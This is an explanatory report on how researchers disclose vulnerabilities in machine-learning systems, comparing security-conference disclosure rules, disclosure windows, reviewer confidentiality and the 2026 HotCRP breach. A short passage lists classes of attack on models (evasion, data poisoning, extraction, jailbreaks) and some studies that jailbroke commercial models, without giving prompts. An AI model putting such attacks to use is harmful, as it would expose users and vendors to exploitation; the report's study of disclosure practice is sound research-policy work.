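# Disclosing vulnerabilities in machine-learning research, and whether ML conferences should adopt disclosure windows

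## What vulnerability disclosure is and how research papers complicate it

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about a security flaw in a product. Whoever finds the flaw has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Researchers and software companies developed most disclosure practices for ordinary programs. Since companies began building machine-learning (ML) models into widely used products, researchers who attack those models have faced the same decisions. They usually also want to publish a paper, which involves people, dates and incentives that a bug report does not.

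When a researcher finds an attack on a model that a company already runs for its customers, publishing it warns users and lets other researchers work on defences, but it also informs anyone who wants to use the attack. Staying silent leaves the flaw in place, and somebody else may find it. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024), a security researcher, describes finding a way to recover part of a language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. He told OpenAI, waited for the fix and then published. One week later, someone else who had found the same attack independently published it too. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, but here silence would probably have delayed the attack's publication only briefly.

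### Three forms of disclosure

Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, distinguish three options for someone who finds a vulnerability. In private disclosure, the finder tells the vendor (the company or project that makes or runs the affected system and could fix it) and never publishes. Attackers learn nothing from the finder, but the vendor can ignore the report unnoticed. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the details without waiting for the vendor. This forces the vendor to act, but attackers can exploit the flaw until a fix exists.

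In coordinated disclosure, which many researchers still call responsible disclosure, a researcher reports a vulnerability privately to the vendor, then publishes it after a fix or at a deadline. The period between the report and publication is the disclosure window, which gives the vendor a limited time to work on a fix. Koch and colleagues call this practice the accepted standard in security research.

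Disclosure terms vary between sources. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, uses "private disclosure" in its guidance *Disclosure Choices* to mean that a vendor warns only its own customers. The guidance also describes limited disclosure, in which the finder makes the flaw public with enough advice for users to protect themselves, but withholds the technical details or the demonstration code. One argument CERT/CC lists for full disclosure, and an important one for science, is that other researchers can reproduce and confirm the finding, which a limited account may not allow.

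### The steps of a report

Koch and colleagues describe four steps for the finder. The finder first identifies a flaw by thinking of a possible attack and testing it, then reproduces the attack until it works reliably and someone else could repeat it from the notes. Next, the finder looks for the responsible party, which may be the supplier of a component, the developer of the product, the platform that distributes it or a government agency. Finally, the finder notifies that party and answers its questions.

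The vendor does most of the remaining work. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other waiting reports, and develops and tests a remedy, which the reporter may confirm. Then the parties publish. CERT/CC puts deployment last, after publication, because the people who run the product still have to install the fix and remain exposed until they do. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Arora and co-authors in which attackers exploited vulnerabilities that had a patch more than those that were secret or published without one. A patch can show attackers where to look, and not everybody installs it promptly.

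A report can get stuck at any of these points. When Carlini wrote his essay, he had kept a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system to himself for some months because he could not find anyone to tell. As a student at Berkeley, he had kept quiet for four years about a flaw in the university's enrolment system, whose builders had long since left. Students had to use the system, so a public warning would have helped attackers and hardly anyone else.

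With ML, the search for a responsible party can also fail because a weakness comes from a training method rather than a single product. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives the example of a weakness common to every classifier trained with one standard method. The method's inventors did not deploy the affected products, and no one has a list of the companies that did.

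### How coordinated disclosure arose

Schneier (2001) recalled in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that in the early years of networked computing, people who found a flaw told the vendor quietly and hoped for a fix. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted the early internet. This led to the first coordinator, a third party that takes a report to the affected vendors and arranges its publication. According to *Communications of the ACM*, two officials at DARPA, the US defence research agency, recommended a response team staffed around the clock, and the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) started at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced it a month later as a service for "research users" of the internet. CERT's coordination centre is today's CERT/CC.

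People reported flaws to CERT, which verified them, alerted the vendors and waited for a fix before telling the public. Many researchers thought this left vendors free to do nothing. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could publish a flaw whether or not the vendor had responded. Its subscribers argued about CERT from early on. Vixie (1994) defended CERT in a message to the list, writing that it did a good service if it reached the vendors before everybody knew about a hole. But he also wrote that attackers usually found a hole and shared it before a defender noticed and told CERT, which weakens the case for secrecy. Some vendors then made a patch, while others ignored the report. According to Vixie, CERT announced that a hole existed but didn't give its details, whereas Schneier remembered CERT publishing the details together with the fix.

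Critics on the list replied that companies prioritized problems by how many people knew about them, and so wrote patches only under the threat of publication. By the time USENIX (1999), an association of computing researchers and administrators, published an article on full disclosure, the practice had about as many critics as supporters. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" in an essay attacking the practice. The phrase "responsible disclosure" goes back to that essay, though Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated" instead of "responsible".

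The compromise was a deadline, which addressed the complaint that vendors could stall but kept the private head start they wanted. CERT adopted a 45-day hold, according to NewsFactor Network's *Full disclosure: how much security info is too much*, and other organisations later settled on 90 days. In a published exchange in 2007, Schneier still argued, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, that secrecy stifles security, while Marcus Ranum opposed disclosing vulnerabilities and Mark Miller of Microsoft defended the middle course. When new owners revived Bugtraq in August 2026, after more than five years of inactivity, one of the first messages again raised the choice between full and coordinated disclosure.

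### The kinds of ML vulnerability

An ML vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its training data or the system around it that an attacker can exploit. Five kinds recur in the research:

- **Evasion:** an attacker presents an input that the model misjudges, so that a filter, for example, lets through what it should stop.
- **Data poisoning:** someone tampers with training data, and models that learn from the data may then misbehave.
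- **Extraction:** an attacker recovers what the vendor meant to keep private, either training data, which may include personal information, or the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.
- **Jailbreaks:** an input makes a model give output that its safeguards should block.
- **Ordinary software bugs:** the programs that load, store and serve models have flaws like any other software, and an attacker may use them to take over a machine.

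The reporting process works well for software bugs because a maintainer can correct the code and release a new version. It is less obvious what a fix would be for the other kinds of flaw, and Carlini argues that the harder a flaw is to patch, the sooner its finder should publish.

### The path of a conference paper

Researchers in security and machine learning publish mainly at conferences. Authors submit a complete manuscript by a fixed deadline. Several members of the program committee, the chairs and reviewers who decide which papers the conference accepts, then review it. At the rebuttal stage, the authors answer the reviews, sometimes with new experiments, and the committee makes its decision. If it accepts the paper, the authors prepare a final version and the conference publishes it, usually around the date of the talks. The process from submission to publication takes months. If the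 committee rejects the paper, the authors generally revise it and submit it to another conference, where the process starts again.

Many authors post a preprint, a public copy of the paper on a server such as arXiv, before or during peer review. Some venues also use open review, in which the public can read submissions, reviews or both.

A paper about a flaw in a running system is therefore subject to two schedules. The vendor's schedule starts when the vendor receives the report and ends when a fix is ready or the disclosure deadline passes. The conference's schedule runs from the submission deadline to the publication date, which the organisers set long in advance for all papers.

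Suppose authors report a flaw to a vendor on 1 March and agree on a 90-day disclosure window, which ends on 30 May. They submit their paper on 15 March. If the conference keeps submissions confidential and publishes in August, the window ends well before the paper appears, and the only outsiders who learn of the attack early are the people handling the submission. If the conference posts every submission on 22 March, the public can read about the attack 21 days after the vendor learned of it. Posting a preprint that day would have the same effect, but the authors would have chosen to do it.

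Disclosure and publication schedules can also conflict late in the process. A reviewer may ask whether the attack works on a second company's model. If the authors test it during the rebuttal and find that it does, the second vendor also needs time, just as the first vendor's window is about to end and the final version of the paper is due.

Authors who wait for a vendor may miss a submission deadline and lose months, and another group may publish first. Carlini's experience suggests that authors can often fit a vendor's schedule with a conference's when the vendor cooperates. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind his model-extraction paper before he made it public and before the paper was presented at ICML, a large ML conference. He gave OpenAI a full 90 days for a different attack, which extracted training data from ChatGPT. The owners of the datasets affected by his poisoning attack put a fix in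 place before he published the attack, which he later presented at IEEE S&P, a security conference. These accounts all come from one author, and they involve vendors that responded and were able to act.

Besides the dates there is the matter of what the paper contains. An advisory can be short, because users mainly need to know what to install. A paper has to convince reviewers that the attack works, and the evidence that convinces them may also be useful to an attacker. Researchers have handled this in different ways:

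- For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, the researchers contacted the affected providers and divided their material in two. The public set has sanitised prompts. The restricted set, with full transcripts, goes only to affected providers and, under confidentiality, to peer-review venues. The researchers also offered a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal with which an auditor can check that everyone received the same unaltered data.
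- For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), which concerns software bugs, the researchers held back details that could enable an attack until they had agreed a timeline with the maintainers. They also sent the complete preprint to Google, Keras, Hugging Face and Skops before circulating it more widely.
- For *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the author withheld the successful prompts from the public but notified none of the three companies, on the ground that the general techniques were already in the literature.

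The reasoning in the *ADVERSA* case is defensible, since a private warning about something everyone knows achieves little. But the author alone judged that the findings contained nothing new, and the companies had no chance to disagree before publication.

### The questions asked in 2018

Whether AI research needed a disclosure norm of its own was already a question in Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 26 authors, from universities, companies and non-profit groups, wrote the report after a workshop at Oxford. Under the heading of "AI 0-day" disclosure (a 0-day is a flaw not yet public, so that defenders have had zero days to prepare) they noted that security researchers commonly tell affected parties before they publish. They then asked, without answering:

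- whether that norm would extend to AI as AI became part of more products;
- whether people should instead presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which would make private reports unnecessary;
- in which safety-critical settings AI was already in use, and what empirical findings should inform a policy;
- whom a finder should notify, how much notice to give, and how institutions could make sure that someone acts on a report;
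- what "patching" means for an AI system, and how to weigh a defence against its costs in resources and accuracy.

They also asked whether vendors should offer bug bounties, which pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, for flaws specific to AI. They raised the possibility of delaying publication of some findings for security reasons, but stressed the benefits of open research and warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial.

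Practice has since changed on some of these points. Carlini recalls that almost nobody was using ML models in 2018, so he and his co-authors published immediately after telling the people whose models they had attacked. He became more careful once the models were widely used.

It is harder to tell whether a field will adopt the norm without a rule, and the nearest evidence comes from privacy research. Koch and colleagues sampled papers published since 2018 at leading security and privacy conferences. In 16 of the 23 security papers, researchers reported telling all the responsible parties about the flaws they had found, compared with 4 of the 19 privacy papers. The samples are small, Koch and colleagues picked papers by keyword, and many of the privacy papers dealt with breaches of data-protection law, where it is less clear that a private report prevents harm. Even so, security and privacy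 researchers share several conferences, and the habit did not simply spread from one group to the other. ML researchers mostly publish at their own conferences, so there is even less reason to expect them to adopt it without a rule.

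## How security conferences review papers on vulnerabilities that are not yet public

Security conferences publish their submission rules in a call for papers. These rules already cover some ML research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) lists new attacks on ML systems among its topics, and USENIX Security accepts papers on data poisoning, jailbreaks and model theft. At both venues, a researcher who breaks a language model has the same obligations to the vendor as one who finds a bug in a browser.

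### The current rule at S&P

For the 2027 symposium, IEEE expects researchers to avoid gratuitous harm to users and, where possible, to protect them. In nearly every case, according to the call, telling the vendor will help. The rule covers any kind of vulnerability in a deployed system, and authors have to do different things at different stages:

1. By the submission deadline, authors should already have told the vendor. IEEE strongly recommends this but does not insist on it. Authors who have not done so must explain why and set out their plan in detail.
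2. During review, a reviewer can flag a paper for the research ethics committee, whose members all belong to the program committee. They check the paper and may suggest that the chairs reject it.
3. By the rebuttal deadline, authors must have told the vendor. If they cannot, they have to email the chairs as soon as possible. The chairs may allow a longer disclosure window, but only in exceptional situations.
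4. At the decision, reviewers may treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject. S&P has no conditional acceptance, so they cannot accept a paper on the understanding that its authors will contact the vendor afterwards.
5. After acceptance, authors have about a month to send the final version, which IEEE then publishes immediately.

The rule requires authors to report the vulnerability to the vendor, but not to wait for a fix. Authors who send their report on the day of the rebuttal deadline have complied even if nobody at the company has read it. The rule also sets no minimum period between the report and publication, so how long the vendor has before publication depends on the conference calendar.

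Authors depend on the chairs when problems come up late in the review. They cannot withdraw a paper once IEEE has sent out the reviews, even if the vendor then asks for more time. For 2027, the committee also assigns each paper one of two rebuttal formats. One allows no new material, and the other allows only what reviewers request. Breaking these instructions means immediate rejection. It isn't clear whether telling reviewers that a vendor now knows about the flaw counts as new material, so careful authors would probably ask first.

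The rule also becomes unenforceable when the committee rejects a paper before the second round of review, the only round with a rebuttal. If the authors have not told the vendor by then, S&P has no further way to make them do so.

Committee members must keep submissions confidential, but authors may post a preprint or give talks while the paper is under review. IEEE does ask them not to advertise their results widely. It also asks them to leave out full CVE identifiers, the industry's catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities, because these could reveal who wrote the paper.

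### What the earlier rule said

The disclosure rule used to be based on the publication date. In IEEE's call for papers for 2021, the committee considered a disclosure window of 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. The call linked the 45-day figure to CERT/CC's policy and the 90-day figure to that of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. Authors had to describe the disclosure steps they had taken or planned, but the call explicitly did not require them to tell the vendor before submitting.

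A year later, IEEE introduced the research ethics committee and added a paragraph about longer windows. IEEE said authors should consider these only in exceptional situations, for example if the vendor had convincing evidence that nobody else knew of the flaw and needed more time to get the fix to everyone. The concern was that vendors might keep flaws from the public for too long. IEEE kept both the range and the added paragraph for 2024 and 2025.

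IEEE changed its policy for the 2026 symposium. It removed the 45-to-90-day period and the sentence that let authors submit before disclosing. The new policy recommends disclosure by submission and requires it by the rebuttal deadline. IEEE notes that it updated the call after the first of two submission cycles, so the new rule may not have applied to papers submitted in June 2025.

The only reason given in the call is that there is no conditional acceptance, so reviewers have to decide on what they know at submission and rebuttal. This makes sense, because in 2021 and 2022 the committee could ask for a major revision or accept a paper subject to minor changes overseen by a committee member, called a shepherd. Either decision would have given reviewers a chance to insist on disclosure before the paper came out. But the reason doesn't explain the timing very well, because acceptance and rejection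 were already the only decisions by 2024, and the old range stayed in place for two more symposia. The organisers may have needed some experience with the new process before they saw the problem, though this is a guess.

The older rule counted back from publication. It was meant to give the vendor a certain number of days, and it also discouraged vendors from taking much longer. The newer rule is tied to a stage of the review, so reviewers can find out whether the authors have told the vendor before deciding on the paper, but it no longer states a number of days for either the vendor or the public.

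The chairs can still grant "longer disclosure windows", a leftover phrase that used to mean longer than 90 days. Now that the 90 days are gone, it could mean a later date for telling the vendor or for publishing the paper, so authors who need either will have to ask the chairs.

### USENIX Security, NDSS and ACM CCS

For its 2026 conference, USENIX expected more at the outset than S&P does. It expected researchers to tell the responsible party as soon as they discovered a vulnerability, unless they had convincing reasons for another timeline. Those reasons had to show that delay was in the interest of users or the public, so wanting to finish the paper first would not be enough. The committee could reject a submission if the researchers had neither told the vendor beforehand nor made a convincing case for waiting.

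Delaying a report leaves less time to fix a flaw before someone else discovers it. USENIX required authors to state whom they had told and what had happened as a result. For widespread flaws, it suggested going through a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

All of this was in ethics guidelines that every author had to follow. Each submission needed an appendix that identified the people and organisations the research might affect, the possible harms, and what the authors had done about them. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Paschal Amusuo, a co-author of a guide to these requirements, told Help Net Security that many researchers, himself included, had considered risks only at the end, when writing the paper. If that is common, authors who first learn of the rule at submission learn of it too late to change when they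 contact the vendor.

For 2027, USENIX has made the appendix optional but strongly encourages it. The organisers expect work that uses established methods to need only limited ethical analysis, and they encourage authors to consult the 2026 guidelines for examples and resources. Reviewers still assess the ethics of each submission and can recommend rejection. The 2027 call does not require disclosure by a particular date, so it is less clear whether authors must still disclose immediately, though a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds if they do not.

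USENIX has a formal publication embargo, but the S&P calls for papers do not include one. Papers from the first of USENIX's two review cycles normally go online after the final-paper deadline, about seven months before the conference. Authors who need more time can ask USENIX to hold a paper until the first day of the symposium, 11 August 2027. In its instructions for the 2026 conference, USENIX asked authors to specify which parts to hold back: the paper, the abstract, the title or the list of authors. This is sensible, since a title alone can reveal the product and the type of attack.

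Papers from the second cycle come out on the first day of the symposium even without an embargo. An embargo can still matter, because in 2026 registered attendees could read the papers online before the event. USENIX releases all embargoed papers on the first day, so a vendor that needs until September would need the authors and organisers to agree on another arrangement.

Attack code raises a similar problem. USENIX wants authors to submit their code and data for review and normally to make them public once the paper is accepted. It lets authors withhold material that is too risky to release, provided they explain in the paper what they are withholding, so reviewers can examine an attack that readers will not receive. One of the reasons listed in 2026 was to stop people from using an attack before defences were in place.

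NDSS and ACM CCS, the other two leading security conferences, have asked for less. According to Koch and colleagues, NDSS has for years told authors who report a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" to discuss their disclosure plan. It added an ethics review board for flagged papers in 2025 and a longer ethics section in 2026. Until 2025, CCS only asked authors whose papers were ethically sensitive to convince reviewers that they had followed proper procedures and tried to minimise harm. In its 2026 call, CCS requires an ethics section from authors who analyse real-world vulnerabilities, and gives responsible disclosure as one example of how to reduce harm. The passages Koch and colleagues quote from the two calls do not include a deadline for telling the vendor.

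### How many days a vendor gets

The current rules don't give the vendor a fixed number of days, so the actual time depends on the conference dates. The table uses IEEE's dates for S&P 2026 and USENIX's dates for USENIX Security '27. It treats the final-paper deadline as the earliest publication date, except where USENIX holds the paper until the symposium.

| Venue and cycle | Vendor learns of the flaw | Paper can appear | Days |
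|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 2026, first cycle | 5 June 2025 (submission) | 17 October 2025 | 134 |
| S&P 2026, first cycle | 25 August 2025 (rebuttal text due) | 17 October 2025 | 53 |
| S&P 2026, second cycle | 13 November 2025 (submission) | 17 April 2026 | 155 |
| S&P 2026, second cycle | 17 February 2026 (rebuttal text due) | 17 April 2026 | 59 |
| USENIX Security '27, first cycle | 25 August 2026 (submission) | 14 January 2027 | 142 |
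| USENIX Security '27, first cycle, with embargo | 25 August 2026 (submission) | 11 August 2027 | 351 |
| USENIX Security '27, second cycle | 26 January 2027 (submission) | 11 August 2027 | 197 |

These figures are approximate. S&P authors who send their final version early may shorten the vendor's time, while USENIX promises only to publish first-cycle papers some time after the deadline, so 142 days is a minimum. Still, a vendor that hears of the flaw by submission has more than four months in every case, well over 90 days, even without an embargo. Peer review ordinarily takes long enough to provide the disclosure window, so the conference doesn't have to delay publication.

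The difficulty is with authors who wait to notify vendors. At S&P, a vendor notified at the rebuttal has 53 or 59 days. Both fall within the old range of 45 to 90 days, so the new rule hasn't changed the shortest permissible window much. In the second cycle, the old 45-day minimum would have let authors wait until 3 March, two weeks after the rebuttal text was due. Authors who understood "publication" to mean the symposium itself, which opened on 18 May, could have waited until 3 April, almost four weeks after learning that the committee had accepted their paper.

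A vendor that heard of the flaw on 17 February and wanted the full 90 days would have needed until 18 May, a month after the final papers were due. To give it 90 days before that deadline, the authors would have had to write by 17 January, two days before IEEE sent out early rejections. Authors who waited to contact the vendor until their paper survived the first round therefore could not offer 90 days without asking the chairs for an exception.

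USENIX's embargo would solve this. If authors in the first cycle tell the vendor on 12 November 2026, the last day of the rebuttal period, a 90-day disclosure window ends on 10 February 2027, one day before the deadline for requesting an embargo. They can request one while the vendor is still working on a fix, and the paper will not appear until August.

Disclosure is harder when a reviewer's question brings in a second vendor during the rebuttal. In the second cycle of S&P 2026, the rebuttal period opened on 12 February and the text was due on 17 February. In those five days, the authors would have had to test the attack on another company's model, find the right contact and send a report, or else email the chairs. If they sent the report in time, the second vendor would have had 59 days, the same as a first vendor notified at the last moment.

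Rejection tends to give vendors more time. Authors who told a vendor about a flaw on 17 February and were rejected on 9 March could next submit to USENIX Security on 25 August, 189 days after their report. Any ordinary disclosure window would have ended by then, so they would already be free to publish the flaw when the new committee reviewed the paper.

### What authors do without a written duty

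In their study of disclosure practice, Koch and colleagues write that all major security venues require disclosure for peer review, but their own survey of calls for papers supports a weaker claim. They read the available calls from 2018 to 2026 for ten highly ranked security and privacy conferences, using archived copies where the originals were gone. They recorded whether each call mentioned disclosure, and whether it covered only security vulnerabilities or privacy problems as well.

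The next table gives each venue's position in the latest call for papers that could be examined. The entries for S&P and USENIX Security follow the wording of their calls and guidelines.

| Venue | What authors must do or discuss about disclosure |
|---|---|
| S&P (2026) | Tell the vendor by the rebuttal deadline, or ask the chairs |
| USENIX Security (2026) | Tell the vendor on discovery, or justify the delay |
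| NDSS (2026) | Discuss a disclosure plan for high-impact vulnerabilities |
| ACM CCS (2026) | Discuss steps to reduce harm, with disclosure as an example |
| RAID (2025) | Discuss possible disclosure steps |
| ACSAC (2025) | Discuss ethics, with a disclosure plan as one possible subject |
| IEEE Euro S&P (2026) | Consider harms in general; an earlier reference to disclosure is gone |
| ACM Asia CCS (2026) | Clarify ethical concerns about critical vulnerabilities; no mention of disclosure |
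| PETS (2026) | Follow ethical principles; no mention of disclosure |
| ESORICS (2026) | Nothing |

Only S&P and USENIX Security expect authors to have told the vendor by some point in the process, and USENIX has since made its position less definite. Of the other eight venues, four mention disclosure without clearly requiring it and four do not mention it. The claim is wrong about CCS even if "major" means only S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS, because CCS's calls did not mention disclosure before 2026. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that most calls have no specific requirement, and elsewhere they describe disclosure as "effectively" a requirement, which is easier to defend. They also treat the S&P wording as unchanged since 2021, so they overlook the duty that IEEE introduced for 2026.

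The written rules are so thin that the habit of disclosure must come largely from somewhere else. In the second part of their study, on what authors report, Koch and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for papers on finding flaws in real systems. A security paper had to contain "vulnerability" and a form of "detect". A privacy paper had to name either the European GDPR or the Californian CCPA, both data-protection laws, and contain a form of "violate". They then read the papers for any mention of contact with the responsible parties.

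| Reported disclosure | Security papers (23) | Privacy papers (19) |
|---|---|---|
| To all responsible parties | 16 | 4 |
| To some of them | 1 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 12 |

Six of the security papers reported no disclosure, and a seventh reported telling only some of the responsible parties. In one of the six, the authors explained that the newest version of the software had already fixed all the flaws. In another, the flaws were in anonymous blockchain programs and the authors had nobody to contact. In the seventh paper, the authors had found too many flaws to check them all. So in at least three of the seven, the authors had thought about disclosure and felt they owed reviewers an explanation, as one would expect if there is a strong custom of disclosing.

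Disclosure is less customary among privacy researchers, even at a security venue. Only one of the five privacy papers sampled from USENIX Security reported it. Koch and colleagues doubt that privacy researchers should adopt a general duty to disclose.

The figure of 16 out of 23 is not an estimate of the share of all security papers whose authors disclose. There were many more matching security papers than privacy papers, so Koch and colleagues grouped each year's venues by the type of disclosure policy in their calls and drew one paper at random from each group. A paper from a small group therefore had a better chance of selection than one from a large group. This method ensures that venues without a policy are represented every year, so in principle it allows a comparison of authors with and without a written duty to disclose. With about eight papers in each group, though, only a very large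 difference would be detectable.

The count may also miss authors who told a vendor but didn't mention it in their paper. Koch and colleagues consider this unlikely, but it would matter most at venues where nobody asks about disclosure. None of the security papers reports any effort beyond notifying the vendor to make sure the flaw was fixed, so the custom, like the S&P rule, seems to end with notification.

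Koch and colleagues mention a possible drawback of broadening such duties. Earlier research found that reviewers sometimes treat vulnerability identifiers as a sign of a paper's importance. If every author had to report on disclosure and its results, reviewers might begin to favour flaws that are easy to report over work that is new and sound, which would disadvantage ML attacks with no single responsible vendor.

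Judging by their titles, none of the 23 security papers describes an attack on an ML model. Three use machine learning to look for flaws in ordinary software, and the rest cover topics such as web applications, network protocols, USB drivers and wireless charging. The search terms probably contributed to this, since researchers who jailbreak a model or extract its training data tend to write about attacks rather than about detecting vulnerabilities. The study is therefore good evidence of what people who find conventional bugs usually do, but much weaker evidence about ML researchers, including those who submit to the same conferences.

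## How well reviewers and submission systems keep papers secret

Peer review gives a vendor months to work on a fix, but only if the attack stays secret during the review. Conferences rely on reviewers to keep papers confidential and on submission software to show each paper only to people authorized to see it. In the winter of 2025–26, the software failed at two large conferences within two months.

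### What reviewers promise

Committee members of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy may share a submission only with qualified external reviewers whom the chairs have approved. At USENIX, external reviewers must also keep submissions confidential, and people may read papers only to evaluate them, except that the chairs, or committee members they designate, may show submissions to the chairs of other conferences to catch authors who submit the same paper to two conferences at once. A paper on an unfixed flaw can therefore reach people outside the committee without anyone breaking a rule.

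USENIX promises the same confidentiality for the code and data that authors submit, and only the assigned reviewers may open them. But authors supply this material through anonymous links, and USENIX recommends an outside service for source code. In the first cycle for 2027, the files must stay available from 28 August to 15 December 2026. USENIX forbids links that track visitors, to protect reviewers' anonymity, so if a link to working attack code gets out, the authors may be unable to tell who has used it.

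The large ML conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR manage their reviews on OpenReview. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, reviewers must keep everything about the process confidential. They may not use ideas, code or results from a submission in their own work until these are public and the authors have given permission. They also may not pass a paper to a student and submit the student's review as their own, because the organisers can only check conflicts of interest for people registered in the system. Anyone who helps needs a formal invitation through OpenReview. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires the committee to keep all information about individual manuscripts confidential and protect the authors' ideas.

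ICLR makes submissions public during review (see the next section), so the main secret is who wrote and who reviewed each paper.

IEEE and USENIX name no penalty in their calls for papers for reviewers who break confidentiality, though the S&P chairs reserve the right to take unspecified measures. ICML may reject the papers that an offending reviewer has submitted as an author, and it keeps a list of offenders that it may give to other conferences and journals on request. NeurIPS sets out penalties for collusion and plagiarism, including a report to the person's home institution, but none for breaking its confidentiality rule.

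ICML's penalties probably deter people who want to publish there, but the organisers can impose them only if they find out who leaked the paper. Unless the system marks each copy, the organisers can't tell from a leaked PDF which reader passed it on. The leak may also have come from the authors, their colleagues or the vendor's staff, who may all know about the attack.

### Reviewers who work for the vendor or a rival

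IEEE lists about 380 committee members for S&P 2027. Some are affiliated with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and Perplexity, all of which make or run systems that other researchers might attack.

The conflict-of-interest rules don't necessarily stop such a person from reviewing an attack on their employer's product. For the 2026 symposium, IEEE defined eight kinds of conflict, all of them ties between a reviewer and an author, such as having recently worked or published together. Authors can describe any other situation they consider a conflict, and the chairs decide. University researchers who had attacked a Google model would have to think to ask the chairs to exclude Google's employees.

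The other venues have similar gaps:

- USENIX excludes reviewers affiliated with an organisation that funds an author, which would cover a vendor that sponsored the research. But it forbids "adversarial" conflicts, and the chairs may strike out a conflict that authors have declared against a potential competitor.
- NeurIPS hides a paper from reviewers who have declared the same institution as one of its authors within the last three years. This doesn't help outsiders who attack a company's model.
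- ICML requires committee members to disclose any conflict, but the rule that excludes them from a decision refers to close ties with the authors.

These rules seem designed to stop reviewers from favouring their friends. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) has one provision that fits the vendor's case better. Committee members must declare competing interests in relation to the work, which the conference's 2024 website defined as interests that could undermine, or appear to undermine, a publication's objectivity. A job at the affected vendor would surely count. However, the stated purpose is to help readers judge possible bias, and a declaration doesn't automatically exclude the reviewer.

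How much harm this does depends on whether the authors have told the vendor. If they have, an employee who reviews the paper learns little that colleagues don't already know. If they haven't, the reviewer knows that the employer's customers are at risk but has promised not to tell its security team. The reviewer can still raise the matter with the chairs, who can press the authors to disclose. The vendor's interests may also influence the review, since recommending rejection would delay bad publicity without leaking anything.

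When a reviewer comes from a rival company, the same attack may also work on that company's model. Under a strict reading of the NeurIPS confidentiality rule, the reviewer could not use the submission to fix the model, so the company's users would remain exposed until the authors told the company or published.

### Reviewers who use AI services

A reviewer who pastes a submission into an AI service gives a copy to the company that runs the service. The company may store the text, and if the paper describes an attack on one of its models, it may receive the attack before the authors have reported it. But the copy may go unread, so the authors cannot count it as a report.

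Conferences disagree about whether reviewers may use AI tools. The *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* from ISCA, a computer architecture conference, ban all AI assistance with reviews. The organisers point out that even a draft review can disclose a paper's contents, and that reviewers could be liable for the breach. They also expect reviewers to destroy their copies of the paper afterwards, which is hard to enforce once an AI service has one. The *Reviewer Guidelines* for ICANN 2026, a neural-network conference, allow reviewers to use language models to understand technical material or improve their writing, provided that they strictly preserve confidentiality. To meet that condition, reviewers have to know how the service they use handles their text.

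NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with any language model it has not approved. For 2026 it planned an experiment in which each reviewer may use a model chosen by the organisers and supplied through OpenReview for some papers, and no model at all for others. NeurIPS doesn't name the company behind the model in its rules for the experiment, so authors who have attacked a commercial model cannot tell whether their paper will pass through that vendor's systems. AAAI, a general AI conference, included AI-generated reviews and summaries in its own 2026 review process.

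ICML has a separate policy on language models in reviewing, and a reviewer who breaks it may have all their own submissions rejected. The S&P call refers to IEEE's general policy, and the AI rules it adds are for authors. USENIX's 2027 call has no AI rule for reviewers. Its general duty of confidentiality presumably covers pasting a paper into an outside service, but a reviewer in a hurry may not think of that as sharing the paper.

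Reviewers who break these rules are also hard to catch. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required people to disclose any use of language models, and ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. When both detectors classified a review as entirely AI-generated, ICLR alerted the area chairs, who oversee the reviews of each paper and recommend a decision. ICLR did this to find poor reviews, and its submissions were public anyway. At a conference with confidential submissions, the same check would miss a reviewer who leaked a paper by giving it to a chatbot to summarise, then wrote the review by hand.

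### The HotCRP breach

Many security conferences, including S&P, USENIX Security and ACM CCS, collect papers through HotCRP software. Kohler (2026), who runs HotCRP.com, reports in *Security notice 202601* that an attacker downloaded the PDFs and attachments of about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026 on the morning of 16 January 2026. Kohler traced this to a flaw in the API, the interface through which other programs use the site, which let any author with a submission download the documents of any other submission. The attacker couldn't pick out a particular paper, change anything, or see the names of authors and reviewers.

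The flaw had existed for 97 days, since 11 October 2025. Kohler's initial investigation found no evidence of bulk downloads from other conferences.

CVE's *HotCRP vulnerable to exposure of submitted documents* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 6.5 out of 10, or "medium". The score is not higher because an attacker could read documents but not alter them or disable the site. It does not reflect what the documents contain, and leaking a paper that describes an unpublished attack on a widely used product could do far more damage than leaking an ordinary manuscript.

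ACM CCS (2026) reported on 27 January that the attacker had taken the files before the submission deadline, when the chairs had not yet assigned any papers. Reviewers' discretion therefore could not have prevented the theft. The chairs contacted the affected authors on the day of the breach and kept a timestamped copy of the stolen material. They invited authors to contact them if they believed someone had taken their ideas. The investigation was still open.

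Neither Kohler nor the chairs have said whether any of the 500 papers described an unfixed vulnerability. Some probably did, given the number of papers and the subject of the conference, but this is a guess. The chairs may be able to find out from their files, which should include the ethics sections that CCS requires for such work.

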